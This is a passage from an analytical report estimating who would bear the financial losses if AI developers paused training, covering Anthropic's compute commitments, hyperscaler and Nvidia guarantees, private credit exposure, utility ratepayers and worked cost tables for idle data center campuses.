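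Other hyperscalers have guaranteed rent on buildings they don't own. Google's guarantees cover up to $44 billion of other companies' data center rent, up from $6.5 billion the previous September (Dina, 2026, *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*). Google offers them to help sell its AI chips. If a pause left those tenants unable to pay, Google would owe rent on buildings designed for chips it had hoped to supply.

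### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic owns very little of the equipment it uses. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reported that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while its signed leases that had not yet started grew to $321.4 billion. By November its purchase and lease obligations came to $900.9 billion, mostly for computing and the infrastructure behind it. The table shows when these obligations fall due, based on Anthropic's amended filing of November 10 as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It assumes that the $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030 includes the first year's payments.

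| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | $30 billion |

Half of the money falls due after 2030, when most of the chips now running will be near or past the end of their working lives. Anthropic may not still be paying for those chips then, because its leases on chips from Broadcom, a chip designer, last five years. Global Data Center Hub quotes a strategy of securing "data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments", so Anthropic can sign for a building now and choose the chips later.

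The longest contracts are for power and buildings. Some have initial terms of 20 years and payments that rise annually. They include take-or-pay payments, and Anthropic bears the fuel costs, with no cap. If the payments rose by 3% a year, 80% of the total would still be due after the first set of chips reached the end of its five-year life. A pause that idled a gas plant would at least reduce the fuel costs.

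Most of the big contracts are hard to leave. The table combines figures from three reports on successive versions of Anthropic's IPO filing. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) provides the figures for the cloud companies, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) provides those for SpaceXAI. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story based on a September draft, provides those for Broadcom.

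| Supplier | Commitment | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | The same, for a breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Mid-2033 | The same, for a breach by Microsoft, or for capacity not delivered |
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five years per lease | Only on a default |
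| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, after early 2027 |

The headline totals overstate what a pause would cost, as the SpaceXAI agreements show. At full delivery, the agreements cost about $3.1 billion a month. If Anthropic paused in April 2027 and gave notice at once, it would owe a little over $9 billion for the notice period and nothing after that. SpaceXAI would then have to find another tenant for the chips.

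Anthropic would still owe Google and Amazon the full contracted amounts during a pause. Its minimum with Google averages $16.5 billion a year, by Sean's calculation, and if it uses less, it pays the difference. Anthropic would therefore have a reason to keep the chips running, because using compute up to the minimum costs it nothing extra. It would gain by selling inference at almost any price. Other companies with chips to rent would have to compete with those prices, so take-or-pay contracts could push rents below the cost of power and upkeep.

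Broadcom has agreed to let Anthropic pay chip rent with up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, instead of cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The interest is normally 9% a year, and Broadcom adds it to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent this way, it would owe $1.56 billion after five years, when the lease on the chips would already have ended.

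### Whether Anthropic could keep paying in a pause

The contracts entitle suppliers to payment, but Anthropic's ability to pay depends on its revenue. It took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion a year. Its commitments average $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030. If a pause held revenue at its present level, that revenue wouldn't cover the payments even if Anthropic had no other expenses.

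Anthropic's revenue would probably keep growing, at least at first. It had grown by 47% in one quarter, and two more quarters like that would take it past $117 billion a year. But many customers could leave if no better model was on the way, and Kahn reports that in June 2026 Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract.

Anthropic has reserves for the first year or two of a pause. At the end of September it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and had $14.8 billion of unused credit, about twice what it owed over the next 12 months. Its stock market listing was to raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees, based on the share count and price range in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Amodei said in December 2025 that the company planned for low growth, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that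 it could still meet its obligations. That plan was for slow customer growth rather than a halt to new models, but the reserves could be used in either case.

OpenAI's position is harder to assess. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), an industry tally, lists $730.4 billion of signed computing contracts for the company. Neither OpenAI nor its suppliers have disclosed whether OpenAI can cancel the contracts behind $688 billion of that total.

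### Subletting, government orders and unfinished sites

The exits that Anthropic has disclosed do not include a government order to stop training. Undisclosed terms may cover one, since Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial contracts it filed, as Rijo notes. American contract law can excuse a party when a government order makes performance impracticable or destroys the purpose of the deal, but this would not cover a pause that Anthropic chose for itself. A ban on training would be a weak excuse, because Anthropic could still lawfully pay for the computers and run finished models on them. Anthropic would have a much stronger argument if the government ordered a full shutdown.

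The right to sublet matters most when a single developer pauses, because rivals still want the chips. If Anthropic is allowed to sublet its capacity, it can recover much of what it owes, and perhaps make a profit while rents are high. If a contract forbids subletting, Anthropic can still sell inference, but only as much as its own customers will buy. The disclosed terms don't show whether subletting is allowed. The right would be worth much less in an industry-wide pause.

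If a government froze new capacity by refusing to issue permits, Anthropic could be released from payments that it would still owe in a training pause. According to AIStockWire, about $451 billion of Anthropic's commitments are future payments on leases that had not started by September 30. Some of these leases depend on the landlord getting finance or permits, and Anthropic can terminate others. It can also cancel any Microsoft capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. The landlord or cloud company would then be left with the unfinished site. For a developer with too much capacity on order, a freeze might cost less than a training pause, even though it is broader.

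### Reactors, fiber and neither

Dedicated power plants are the closest thing on an AI campus to Shoreham or Midland. They last for decades, stay in place, and sometimes have a single customer. Midland failed partly because Dow, a customer, could leave, which is why builders of gas plants for AI want 20-year take-or-pay contracts. Still, an idle gas plant has better prospects than an idle reactor. Once connected to the grid, it can supply other customers without being converted, and it has nothing radioactive to clean up.

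Grid connections, substations and building shells are more like fiber. They can outlast the company that paid for them and be useful to a later owner, as Global Crossing's cables were. But unlike fiber, which was in surplus from the moment it lost its value, powered sites are scarce today. They would become plentiful only if a pause cut demand for new ones, which a short pause probably would not do.

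Chips don't fit the stranded-asset precedents, because operators can switch them to different work in a day and they wear out within years. Cooling and internal wiring don't fit well either. They can run for 15 or 20 years, but denser racks may make them useless long before that, and unlike chips, they can't be moved to a new owner's site.

The part of an AI data center most like a reactor is the gas plant that powers it. At recent prices, a one-gigawatt plant costs perhaps $2 billion to $2.5 billion, only about 5% of the cost of the campus it serves, but the contract to pay for it may run four times as long as the lease on the chips.

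## Who would bear the loss without utility ratepayers

A regulated electric utility has no competitors in its territory, and a state commission sets its prices. The commission works out how much the utility may collect each year:

revenue requirement = running costs + taxes + depreciation + (allowed return × rate base)

The rate base is the part of a utility's investment that customers have not yet paid off, excluding any spending the commission considers imprudent. Suppose a utility builds a $1 billion plant that will last 40 years, and the commission allows a 7% return on the rate base. In the first year, customers pay $25 million for depreciation and $70 million for the return. If the utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, that comes to 0.95 cents per kilowatt-hour. If sales then fall by a fifth, the commission can raise the charge to 1.19 cents so that the utility still collects $95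 million. If the plant closes early, the commission can let the utility keep charging customers for it, which is how Long Island's customers came to pay for most of the Shoreham nuclear plant.

Unlike a utility, the owner of AI chips can't raise prices to recover its losses when demand falls by a fifth. It has to charge less, because its customers can go elsewhere. Customers under contract must keep paying, but their contracts last only a few years and they may not have the money. Shareholders therefore take the first loss. The federal government shares it automatically, since a profitable company that earns $100 less because of a pause also pays $21 less in corporate income tax. How the rest is divided depends on who owns the chips, who lent the money to buy them, and who promised to make up a shortfall.

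### Whether the hyperscalers could absorb it

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta could lose a great deal on chips without coming near bankruptcy because their other businesses are profitable. John Williams, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, was not very worried about the growth in AI borrowing because companies with high earnings were managing it, according to The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026).

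The five hyperscalers' cash is tighter than it used to be, though, now that their capital spending exceeds what their operations bring in. By May, members of an advisory panel whose minutes the New York Fed (2026) published had observed that companies had mostly paid for AI out of their own cash flow but increasingly had to raise money from outside.

A pause would relieve some of this pressure, because building uses up the cash. Suppose the five bring in $750 billion a year and put $800 billion into capital spending, so they have to raise $50 billion. If a pause reduces their earnings by $100 billion a year and they cut capital spending by a quarter, they bring in $650 billion, spend $600 billion, and have $50 billion left over. Their shareholders are still poorer because of the lost earnings, but the companies don't run short of money. A reactor owner such as LILCO had no other large budget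 to cut.

This only works if the companies can cut their spending, and they have already committed to a lot of it. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports figures the Federal Reserve published in November 2026 on how seven companies are paying for data centers: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Together they have signed more than $1 trillion of leases that have not started and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. Their reported debt, which excludes these commitments, is more than $800 billion.

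The $3 trillion is a maximum, and the Fed warns against comparing it with debt. The figure adds up payments due over decades at face value, but $100 of rent due in 15 years is worth only about $36 today at a 7% discount rate. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion.

| Type of promise | Total | Largest single company |
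|---|---|---|
| Leases that have not started | $1.14 trillion | Microsoft, $329 billion |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | Alphabet, $707 billion |
| Guarantees for other companies | $115 billion | Alphabet, $51 billion |

Only about 4% of the total would cover another company's failure. The rest is for buildings, chips, power and other things that the seven companies have ordered for themselves. Some of it has little to do with AI, since Alphabet's $707 billion includes contracts for content as well as for supplies and energy. The total may also count some chips more than once, because Nvidia's $279 billion of orders with its own suppliers will go partly into chips that Microsoft or Meta has already agreed to buy. Only one company would bear the loss on those chips. For example, Nvidia would be left with the parts if Microsoft canceled its order, and Microsoft would be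 left with the chips if it didn't.

Cape Fear's breakdown makes a chain of bankruptcies look less likely, but the hyperscalers' own losses in a pause are still a concern, because they couldn't easily cut their spending on leases and orders. In the example above, if contracts had already fixed 90% of next year's $800 billion, the companies could cut at most $80 billion and would have to borrow another $70 billion during the pause.

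The four largest could probably do that for a year or two. Oracle is in a weaker position than averages for "the hyperscalers" suggest. It earns far less than the others, and much of its expansion is for OpenAI.

### Losses on borrowed money

Specialist GPU clouds, which often use their chips as collateral, could absorb much less of the loss. CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion this way in 2023, and Finviz lists later loans to it of $7.5 billion and $2.6 billion. A rival, Fluidstack, has reportedly raised more than $10 billion with Nvidia chips as collateral. Brian Judge points out on interest.co.nz that the repayment dates are fixed while AI revenue is uncertain.

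Suppose a GPU cloud owns $10 billion of chips. Its shareholders put in $2 billion, and it raised $1 billion by selling bonds with no collateral behind them. The other $7 billion was a loan from a private credit fund, which lends directly to companies instead of buying their bonds on a market. The fund took the chips as collateral for the loan and borrowed $2.8 billion of the money from a bank. Then a pause cuts the chips' value to $5 billion, the cloud defaults before repaying any of the loan, and the fund sells the chips.

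| Who put up the money | Amount | Gets back | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders of the cloud | $2.0 billion | Nothing | $2.0 billion |
| Bondholders | $1.0 billion | Nothing | $1.0 billion |
| Investors in the credit fund | $4.2 billion | $2.2 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Bank that lent to the fund | $2.8 billion | $2.8 billion | Nothing |
| Total | $10.0 billion | $5.0 billion | $5.0 billion |

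The bank is safe until the chips have lost 72% of their value. The fund's investors are much more exposed, and they may be investing other people's retirement savings. Lichtenberg reports that the Fed found the riskier data center debt was held by high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (investment funds that lend to smaller firms) and other private lenders.

Buyers of the safer debt depend on the hyperscalers. One example is Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana, which is funded by bonds. The investment firm PIMCO packages this debt for investors to trade, according to a letter to the Treasury Secretary published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Cape Fear puts Meta's guarantees at $28 billion, and Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) gives the same figure for a single Meta guarantee. If that is the cap at Hyperion, it is well above both the $15 billion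 assumed in the earlier example and the roughly $24 billion the project would still owe in 2033. Bondholders would then lose nothing if Meta left that year, however little the campus sold for, as long as Meta could pay. Meta's shareholders would bear the whole fall in value.

The largest American bank holding companies have nearly $1 trillion of exposure to AI, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). This includes their dealings with big technology companies, data center developers, private credit funds and utilities, so much of it is exposure to borrowers that would survive a pause, such as Microsoft or an electric company. A 10% loss would be about $100 billion. In its 2025 stress test, the Fed judged that 22 large banks could lose about $550 billion in a severe recession and still meet their minimum capital requirements. A pause that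 also caused a recession would add AI losses to the recession's other losses, but these figures suggest the banks could cope, and the Fed describes the banking system as sound.

The size of the links between banks and private credit is less certain. The Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, counted about $220 billion of bank credit lines to private lenders, according to Shaping Tomorrow, while commercial estimates run from $270 billion to $500 billion. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that this kind of uncertainty can make a sell-off worse because investors don't know where the risk is. In a pause, lenders might refuse to refinance a sound GPU cloud company because they couldn't tell it from a failing one, so more companies would fail than the fall in chip values alone would cause.

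### Nvidia's promises

A guarantee changes who pays when a chip loses value, but not how much value it loses. In August 2026 Nvidia announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Roytburg (2026) reported that most of the money would come from outside investors, limiting Nvidia's own risk. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes the arrangement in *AI chip financing*. A separate company borrows money to buy chips from Nvidia and leases them out, and the rent repays the lenders, who include insurers and pension funds. Nvidia guarantees that the chips will keep at least 25% of their original value throughout the lease.

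The promise is worth much less early in a lease than near its end. The table shows an example with $100 million of chips that would normally lose $20 million of value a year. The company that owns them has borrowed $90 million and repays it evenly over five years. It assumes that an industry-wide training pause halves the chips' value and that the tenant stops paying.

| Tenant stops paying after | Loan outstanding | Chips sell for | Nvidia pays | Lenders lose |
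|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $72 million | $40 million | Nothing | $32 million |
| 2 years | $54 million | $30 million | Nothing | $24 million |
| 3 years | $36 million | $20 million | $5 million | $11 million |
| 4 years | $18 million | $10 million | $15 million | Nothing |

If a pause came soon after the chips arrived, the lenders would bear the whole loss, because new chips at half price would still be worth more than 25% of what they cost. This is the more likely case, since so many chips are new. Nvidia would pay mainly for chips that were already old.

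The terms may also be looser than Pinsent Masons suggests. Under the terms quoted in Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026), Nvidia "may provide a residual-value support mechanism for up to 25%", deal by deal, so some leases might have no guarantee. In others, Nvidia might cover the first losses up to 25% of the purchase price, in which case it would pay $25 million of the $32 million in the first row. Lenders appear cautious either way. Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) found that banks and investors value the chips and the infrastructure around them less highly than Nvidia does.

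Nvidia has made a different promise to some GPU clouds. It will rent any chips they can't rent to others, in return for a share of their revenue above a set level. *Nvidia's Next Move?* (Patrizio, 2026) explains that banks used to want a long contract with a hyperscaler before lending for chips, but now accept Nvidia's credit instead. A training pause would trigger this promise much sooner than the 25% floor. The GPU clouds would have idle chips within weeks, and Nvidia would have to pay for computing it had no use for, or resell it cheaply in competition with its own customers.

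Nvidia's largest single guarantee is for a campus in Pike County, Ohio, which SB Energy, owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build and OpenAI has leased for 20 years. The guarantee is capped at $105 billion and pays only if OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent. According to *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026), SB Energy must first try to find another tenant at the same price, then try to sell, before it can claim the shortfall from Nvidia. OpenAI must repay whatever Nvidia pays. Dina concludes that Nvidia is backing the buildings and not the rent, but Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* describes support for "defined portions of lease and power payments" as well as for the site's residual value.

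In a pause, what triggers the guarantee matters more than that distinction. If OpenAI could afford the pause, it would cost Nvidia nothing in Ohio, even with half the campus idle, because OpenAI would still owe the rent. If OpenAI couldn't afford it, its promise to repay Nvidia would be worth very little. The guarantee takes effect in stages as buildings open between 2028 and 2030, so it wouldn't protect lenders if a freeze on new capacity stopped construction in 2027.

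If Nvidia backed a quarter of the full $500 billion, it could owe up to $125 billion on the chips and $105 billion in Ohio, or $230 billion in all. That is almost three times the $80.5 billion in cash and short-term investments it held in April 2026. The payments would never all fall due at once, and most would probably never fall due. But a freeze that led to claims on Nvidia would also cut its sales, so lenders who treat Nvidia's credit and the value of its chips as separate protections overestimate how well they are protected.

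### Broadcom and Google behind Anthropic

Broadcom is closer to a lender than a guarantor, because it will accept notes as payment for some of Anthropic's chip rent. If a pause left Anthropic short of money, Broadcom's first loss would be late or missed payments of interest and principal on those notes. By Cape Fear's count, Broadcom has also guaranteed $29 billion for other companies.

Google has agreed to cover the rent on part of a Louisiana site if the tenant, Fluidstack, doesn't pay. The bitcoin miner Hut 8 leased 245 MW there to Fluidstack in December 2025, for 15 years and $7 billion, as part of a plan to supply Anthropic. Fluidstack is a young company, and few banks would have lent against its promise to pay about $470 million a year until the 2040s. With Google's guarantee, Hut 8 could borrow most of the cost of the building.

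If Anthropic paused by itself, Google would probably have nothing to pay, since rivals would want the space. If an industry-wide pause bankrupted Fluidstack, Google would owe the rent, but it could also use the building. Google would also lose money on its stake in Anthropic and on the computing it sells to Anthropic. It could survive all three losses together. Hut 8's lenders would be better protected than Google's shareholders, who might not know that Google had guaranteed the rent owed to a bitcoin miner for a building in Louisiana.

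All these guarantees make a pause easier for small companies to survive and more expensive for large ones. They also make it cheaper for small companies to build, which increases the number of chips and buildings a pause could affect. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) adds that when suppliers help pay for their customers' purchases, it is hard to tell how much real demand there is.

### The ratepayers who do exist

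Chips have no ratepayers to absorb a loss, but the power plants and lines that supply them often do. In August 2025 Louisiana's Public Service Commission let the utility Entergy build three gas plants to supply Meta's Hyperion data center. The plants have a capacity of about 2,260 MW, cost an estimated $3.2 billion, and go into Entergy's rate base like any other plant. Meta has a 15-year contract with minimum payments meant to cover the plants' yearly cost, and it owes a further payment if it leaves early. A new gas plant should run for 30 years or more, so other customers carry the risk after Meta's contract ends. They also share the cost of a transmission line, which Entergy estimated at about $550 million.

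The table applies the utility formula to the three plants. It assumes a 30-year life and a 7% return, and ignores taxes and running costs. It also assumes that 950,000 households pay 40% of the bill and shops and factories pay the rest.

| When Meta's payments stop | Cost still to recover | Charge in the first year | Average household's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the plants open, with no exit payment | $3.2 billion | $331 million | $139 |
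| When the contract ends after 15 years | $1.6 billion | $219 million | $92 |

The line would add at most about $22 a year for each household. Shoreham cost the average household $424 in 1994 alone, when a dollar bought about twice as much. Unlike Shoreham's reactor, which produced nothing, Entergy's gas plants are connected to the grid and could replace older plants or supply new factories. Every megawatt sold elsewhere would reduce the charge to Entergy's customers.

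The outcome in the table's first row is also very unlikely. Meta would have to stop paying altogether, and a pause that left its advertising business alone would not force it to do that. A training pause might not reduce the plants' sales by much, since chips that switch to inference still use electricity. Households are more at risk from a long freeze or a permanent shutdown that made Meta leave in the 2040s, when the contract would no longer protect them.

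To address the risk for power lines, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved special terms in July 2025 for new data centers of more than 25 MW on the network of AEP Ohio, which delivers electricity but doesn't own power plants. For up to 12 years, including an initial ramp-up period, each data center must pay for at least 85% of the capacity it asked for, even if it uses less. It must show that it can afford this, and it owes an exit fee if it cancels. A data center that reserved 1,000 MW and cut its use to 300 MW in a pause would still pay for 850 MW.

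A pause of two or three years would therefore cost AEP Ohio's other customers almost nothing, provided the data centers stayed solvent. The terms work like the take-or-pay contracts in the previous section, and they add to what a developer owes while its chips are idle. They also discourage overbuilding. Requests to connect data centers to AEP Ohio's network reportedly fell from about 30,000 MW to 13,000 MW once the terms were in place, so more than half of the demand that the company might have built for was too uncertain for developers to commit to paying for it.

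At the Pike County campus, the protection for households depends more on promises. The campus is planned to have 10 GW of new power generation, and The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA, SB Energy Partner for 8 GW AI Data Center Campus* reports that the plan also includes $4.2 billion of investment in the regional grid. NVIDIA (2026) says the project will pay for its own power infrastructure, which protects households as long as the project has money. If OpenAI and SB Energy both failed, the new lines would still be there, and regulators would have to decide who should pay for them.

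In some states, a pause would lower household bills. PJM, which runs the electricity market for 13 states and the District of Columbia, holds auctions in which plant owners offer to have their plants available in a later year. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost for 2025–26 to data centers, including some not yet built. All customers pay that cost through their bills. If an industry-wide pause reduced expected data center demand, prices at later auctions would fall, and households' savings would come out of plant owners' revenue. A pause is therefore most likely to raise bills where a utility has built its own plants for a data center, as in Louisiana, and to lower them where a market sets the price.

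### Who would try to stop a pause

Very few people could veto a voluntary pause. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of those at Alphabet, so outside shareholders there can neither force a pause nor prevent one. Lenders and landlords can't normally forbid a developer to stop training, but they can refuse to change the terms of a contract. A developer that can't cover its minimum payments during a pause will then have to resume training, find new money, or fail. Google and Amazon have this kind of power over a company in Anthropic's position, but they have little reason to use it harshly against a customer they partly own.

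A government can order an industry-wide pause without the consent of those who would lose money, so they would have to lobby against it. How hard they lobby would depend on who has guaranteed the debt. A lender whose loan is guaranteed by Google or Meta would have less reason to worry about a pause, but the guarantor would have to cover the lender's losses. Nvidia would have the most reason to object, because on top of its guarantees it would lose sales and its stakes in its customers would fall in value. Any compensation would need a vote in Congress.

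Cloud companies and landlords would care most about the wording of an order, because a shutdown would give tenants a much better legal excuse for not paying than a training pause would. If tenants stopped paying, the loss would pass to the landlords and then to their lenders. A cloud company with strong take-or-pay contracts might therefore accept a training pause but strongly oppose a shutdown. Utilities whose customers owe minimum payments should be close to neutral. Builders, their workers and the towns that expect tax revenue would oppose a freeze on new capacity.

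Investors don't seem to have prepared for this. According to Axios, one assumption behind the new financing deals is that there will be no political limits on data centers. If such limits are imposed, investors will probably ask the government for compensation, though it could reasonably reply that they were paid to take risks.

Some of those bearing the loss might still get help. Banks look the least likely to need it. When a life insurer fails, state guaranty associations protect its customers up to set limits and charge the cost to other insurers. Many states let those insurers deduct the charge from their taxes, so taxpayers would cover part of the loss without anybody voting for a rescue. A government might also save a leading AI developer because government agencies used its models, or to keep a foreign company from buying them.

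The AI Now Institute's *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks* proposes to reduce this pressure in advance by keeping pension funds out of speculative data center debt, or making them sell what they already hold. The institute is worried about a market crash, but the idea would matter just as much for a pause. It is much harder for politicians to tell retired teachers that they made a bad bet than to tell hedge fund owners, and a government that expected to do so might put off the pause.

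## What a pause would cost under different assumptions

The one-gigawatt campus described earlier costs $41 billion, of which $28 billion is for computing equipment and $13 billion is for buildings and power. This illustrative example assumes that the equipment lasts five years, the rest lasts 25, and a pause stops the campus's work one year after it opens. For simplicity, it also assumes that each part loses value at a constant rate, and that its value at any time equals what it would still have earned, after running costs, without the pause. A very profitable campus would be worth more than it cost, so a pause could cause a larger loss.

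Newer chips would make the campus more expensive. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, estimates that a data center built with Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips would cost $47 billion per gigawatt (Wccftech, *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*). At that price, the losses below would be roughly 15% higher.

### One campus, stopped after a year

By the time the pause begins, the equipment has lost $5.6 billion in value, and the buildings and power have lost about $0.5 billion. The table compares the campus with a $41 billion asset that lasts 40 years, as a reactor might.

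| | AI campus | 40-year asset |
|---|---|---|
| Value when the halt begins | $34.9 billion | $40 billion |
| Loss if idle for two years | $12.2 billion | $2 billion |
| Loss if abandoned, with no other use | $34.9 billion | $40 billion |

A two-year halt costs the campus six times as much as it costs the reactor, because two years is 40% of the chips' life but only 5% of the reactor's. A permanent halt costs the campus about $5 billion less than it costs the reactor, because the chips had fewer years of use left. A shorter asset life therefore raises the relative cost of a temporary halt and lowers that of a permanent one.

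The saving from a permanent halt is small here because the campus is new. If the halt came after three years, the campus would lose $22.6 billion and the reactor $37.9 billion. If it came after five years, when the campus owner would be about to buy new chips, the campus would lose $10.4 billion and the reactor $35.9 billion. The difference between a temporary pause and a permanent halt also disappears sooner for chips than for the reactor, because a one-year-old chip is worthless after four years idle, whether or not training resumes.

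These estimates assume that the chips sit idle. If they run inference and earn 70% of what they earned before, their two-year loss falls from $11.2 billion to $3.4 billion. The buildings and power lose 30% of $1 billion instead of all of it, because income from inference still covers the rest, so the whole campus loses $3.7 billion. That is still more than the idle reactor's straight-line loss, but much closer to it.

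By the same arithmetic, a two-week pause like OpenAI's would cost about $235 million if it left a whole one-gigawatt campus idle, and a six-week pause like Anthropic's would cost about $700 million. The actual losses on chips were presumably much smaller per gigawatt, because both companies kept most of their chips in use.

### Adding interest

Straight-line sums leave out the cost of the money tied up in an asset. To repay its cost with interest at a rate *r* over *n* years, an asset must earn the following amount each year:

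yearly earnings = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

The capital recovery factor is the fraction of an asset's upfront cost that it must earn each year to repay that cost with interest. At 10% interest, the factor is 0.264 for the computing equipment and 0.110 for the buildings and power, so the campus must earn $7.4 billion plus $1.4 billion, or $8.8 billion a year. If a pause idled the campus for two years, the lost earnings would be worth $15.3 billion, discounted to the start of the pause.

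The research group Epoch AI uses factors of 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings in its model of a one-gigawatt data center. With those factors, this campus would need to earn $8.4 billion a year, which is between the results at 7% and 10% interest.

| Interest rate | Campus, idle two years | 40-year asset, idle two years | Campus, abandoned | 40-year asset, abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
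| None | $12.2 billion | $2 billion | $34.9 billion | $40.0 billion |
| 7% | $14.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $35.9 billion | $40.8 billion |
| 10% | $15.3 billion | $7.3 billion | $36.3 billion | $40.9 billion |

Including interest narrows the gap between chips and reactors. An idle reactor barely ages, but its owner still has to pay for its financing, which is how Shoreham ran up $2 billion of interest. At 10% interest, a temporary halt costs the campus about twice as much as the reactor. The straight-line figures, which leave out interest, put it at six times and so exaggerate the difference.

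### Changing the life and the earnings

The next table shows the loss on the whole campus from a two-year pause. It returns to straight-line values and varies the two most disputed assumptions.

| Life of the chips | Idle | Earning 50% as much | Earning 70% as much | Earning 90% as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $19.7 billion | $9.9 billion | $5.9 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 5 years | $12.2 billion | $6.1 billion | $3.7 billion | $1.2 billion |
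| 7 years | $9.0 billion | $4.5 billion | $2.7 billion | $0.9 billion |

If Michael Burry is right that chips last only two to three years, a two-year pause would use up most or all of the useful life of a new campus's chips, but it would cost the owner of three-year-old chips almost nothing. The cost of a pause therefore depends on how old the chips are as well as how long they last.

The loss depends even more on what the chips earn than on how long they last. Assuming the chips last seven years instead of three roughly halves the loss, while assuming they make 70% of their former earnings instead of sitting idle cuts it by more than two-thirds. But rents have to stay fairly high for earnings to reach 70%. In the earlier example, a chip that rents for $10,000 a year and costs $1,500 to run earns $8,500, and the rent can fall by only about a quarter before earnings drop below 70% of that.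 If the rent halves, earnings fall to 41%.

Straight-line depreciation may overstate the loss on idle chips, because they don't wear out and they become obsolete more slowly in a freeze. If an idle chip lost value at half the usual rate, two idle years would cost the campus $6.6 billion.

### The whole fleet

Chips are short-lived, but whether their owners have already recovered most of what they spent also depends on how fast they have been buying. Suppose every chip lasts five years, and the chips bought in any year are on average six months old at the end of it. The table shows how much of each year's purchases is still unrecovered, for a fleet built with constant spending and for one built with spending that doubled every year.

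| Bought | Cost not yet recovered | Spending, if constant | Spending, if doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 90% | 1 | 16 |
| Last year | 70% | 1 | 8 |
| Two years ago | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| Three years ago | 30% | 1 | 2 |
| Four years ago | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Whole fleet | | 50% unrecovered | 73% unrecovered |

If spending is constant, half of the cost of the chips in service is unrecovered. If spending doubles every year, chips bought this year account for more than half of the cost, and the unrecovered share rises to 73%. Fast growth therefore offsets part of the benefit of the chips' short lives. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026), Epoch AI found that capital spending by the major AI builders was growing by about 70% a year, which would leave 69% unrecovered.

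Chips' short lives still limit the sums at risk. If owners spent the same amount each year on chips or on assets lasting 40 years, half of the cost would be unrecovered in either case, but that half would equal two and a half years of spending for chips and 20 years for the longer-lived assets.

Growth in spending makes less difference when the pause is temporary. If chips sat idle for two years, owners would lose 32% of what they paid for a fleet built with constant spending, and 38% for one built with doubling spending. The fast-growing fleet loses more because a smaller share of its chips are near the end of their lives, with less than two years of use left to lose.

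Idling all of the five hyperscalers' computing equipment for two years would cost roughly $405 billion. Their capital spending is on course to double from about $400 billion in 2025 to $800 billion in 2026. The estimate assumes that spending also doubled in each earlier year, and that 68% of it went on computing equipment, as at the example campus. On those assumptions, the equipment would have cost about $1.05 trillion, of which $770 billion would be unrecovered. The estimate is probably high, because earlier growth was slower and some of the spending went on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI.

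### The campus in each kind of pause

The table compares the four kinds of pause by how much of its former earnings a campus would keep. The rents come from the earlier example of a chip with four years of work left, where inference uses half of all computing when the pause begins and users spend the same total on it however far the price falls. To estimate the loss, the table multiplies the campus's straight-line value by the share of earnings lost, ignoring interest.

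| Kind of pause | Earnings kept over two years | Two-year loss | Four-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-developer pause, with chips sublet | 94% | $0.7 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Industry-wide training pause | 40% | $7.3 billion | $15.4 billion |
| Freeze on new capacity, inference growing 25% a year | 55% | $5.5 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Freeze on new capacity, inference not growing | 47% | $6.5 billion | $9.9 billion |
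| Full shutdown | None | $12.2 billion | $24.5 billion |

#### A lone developer

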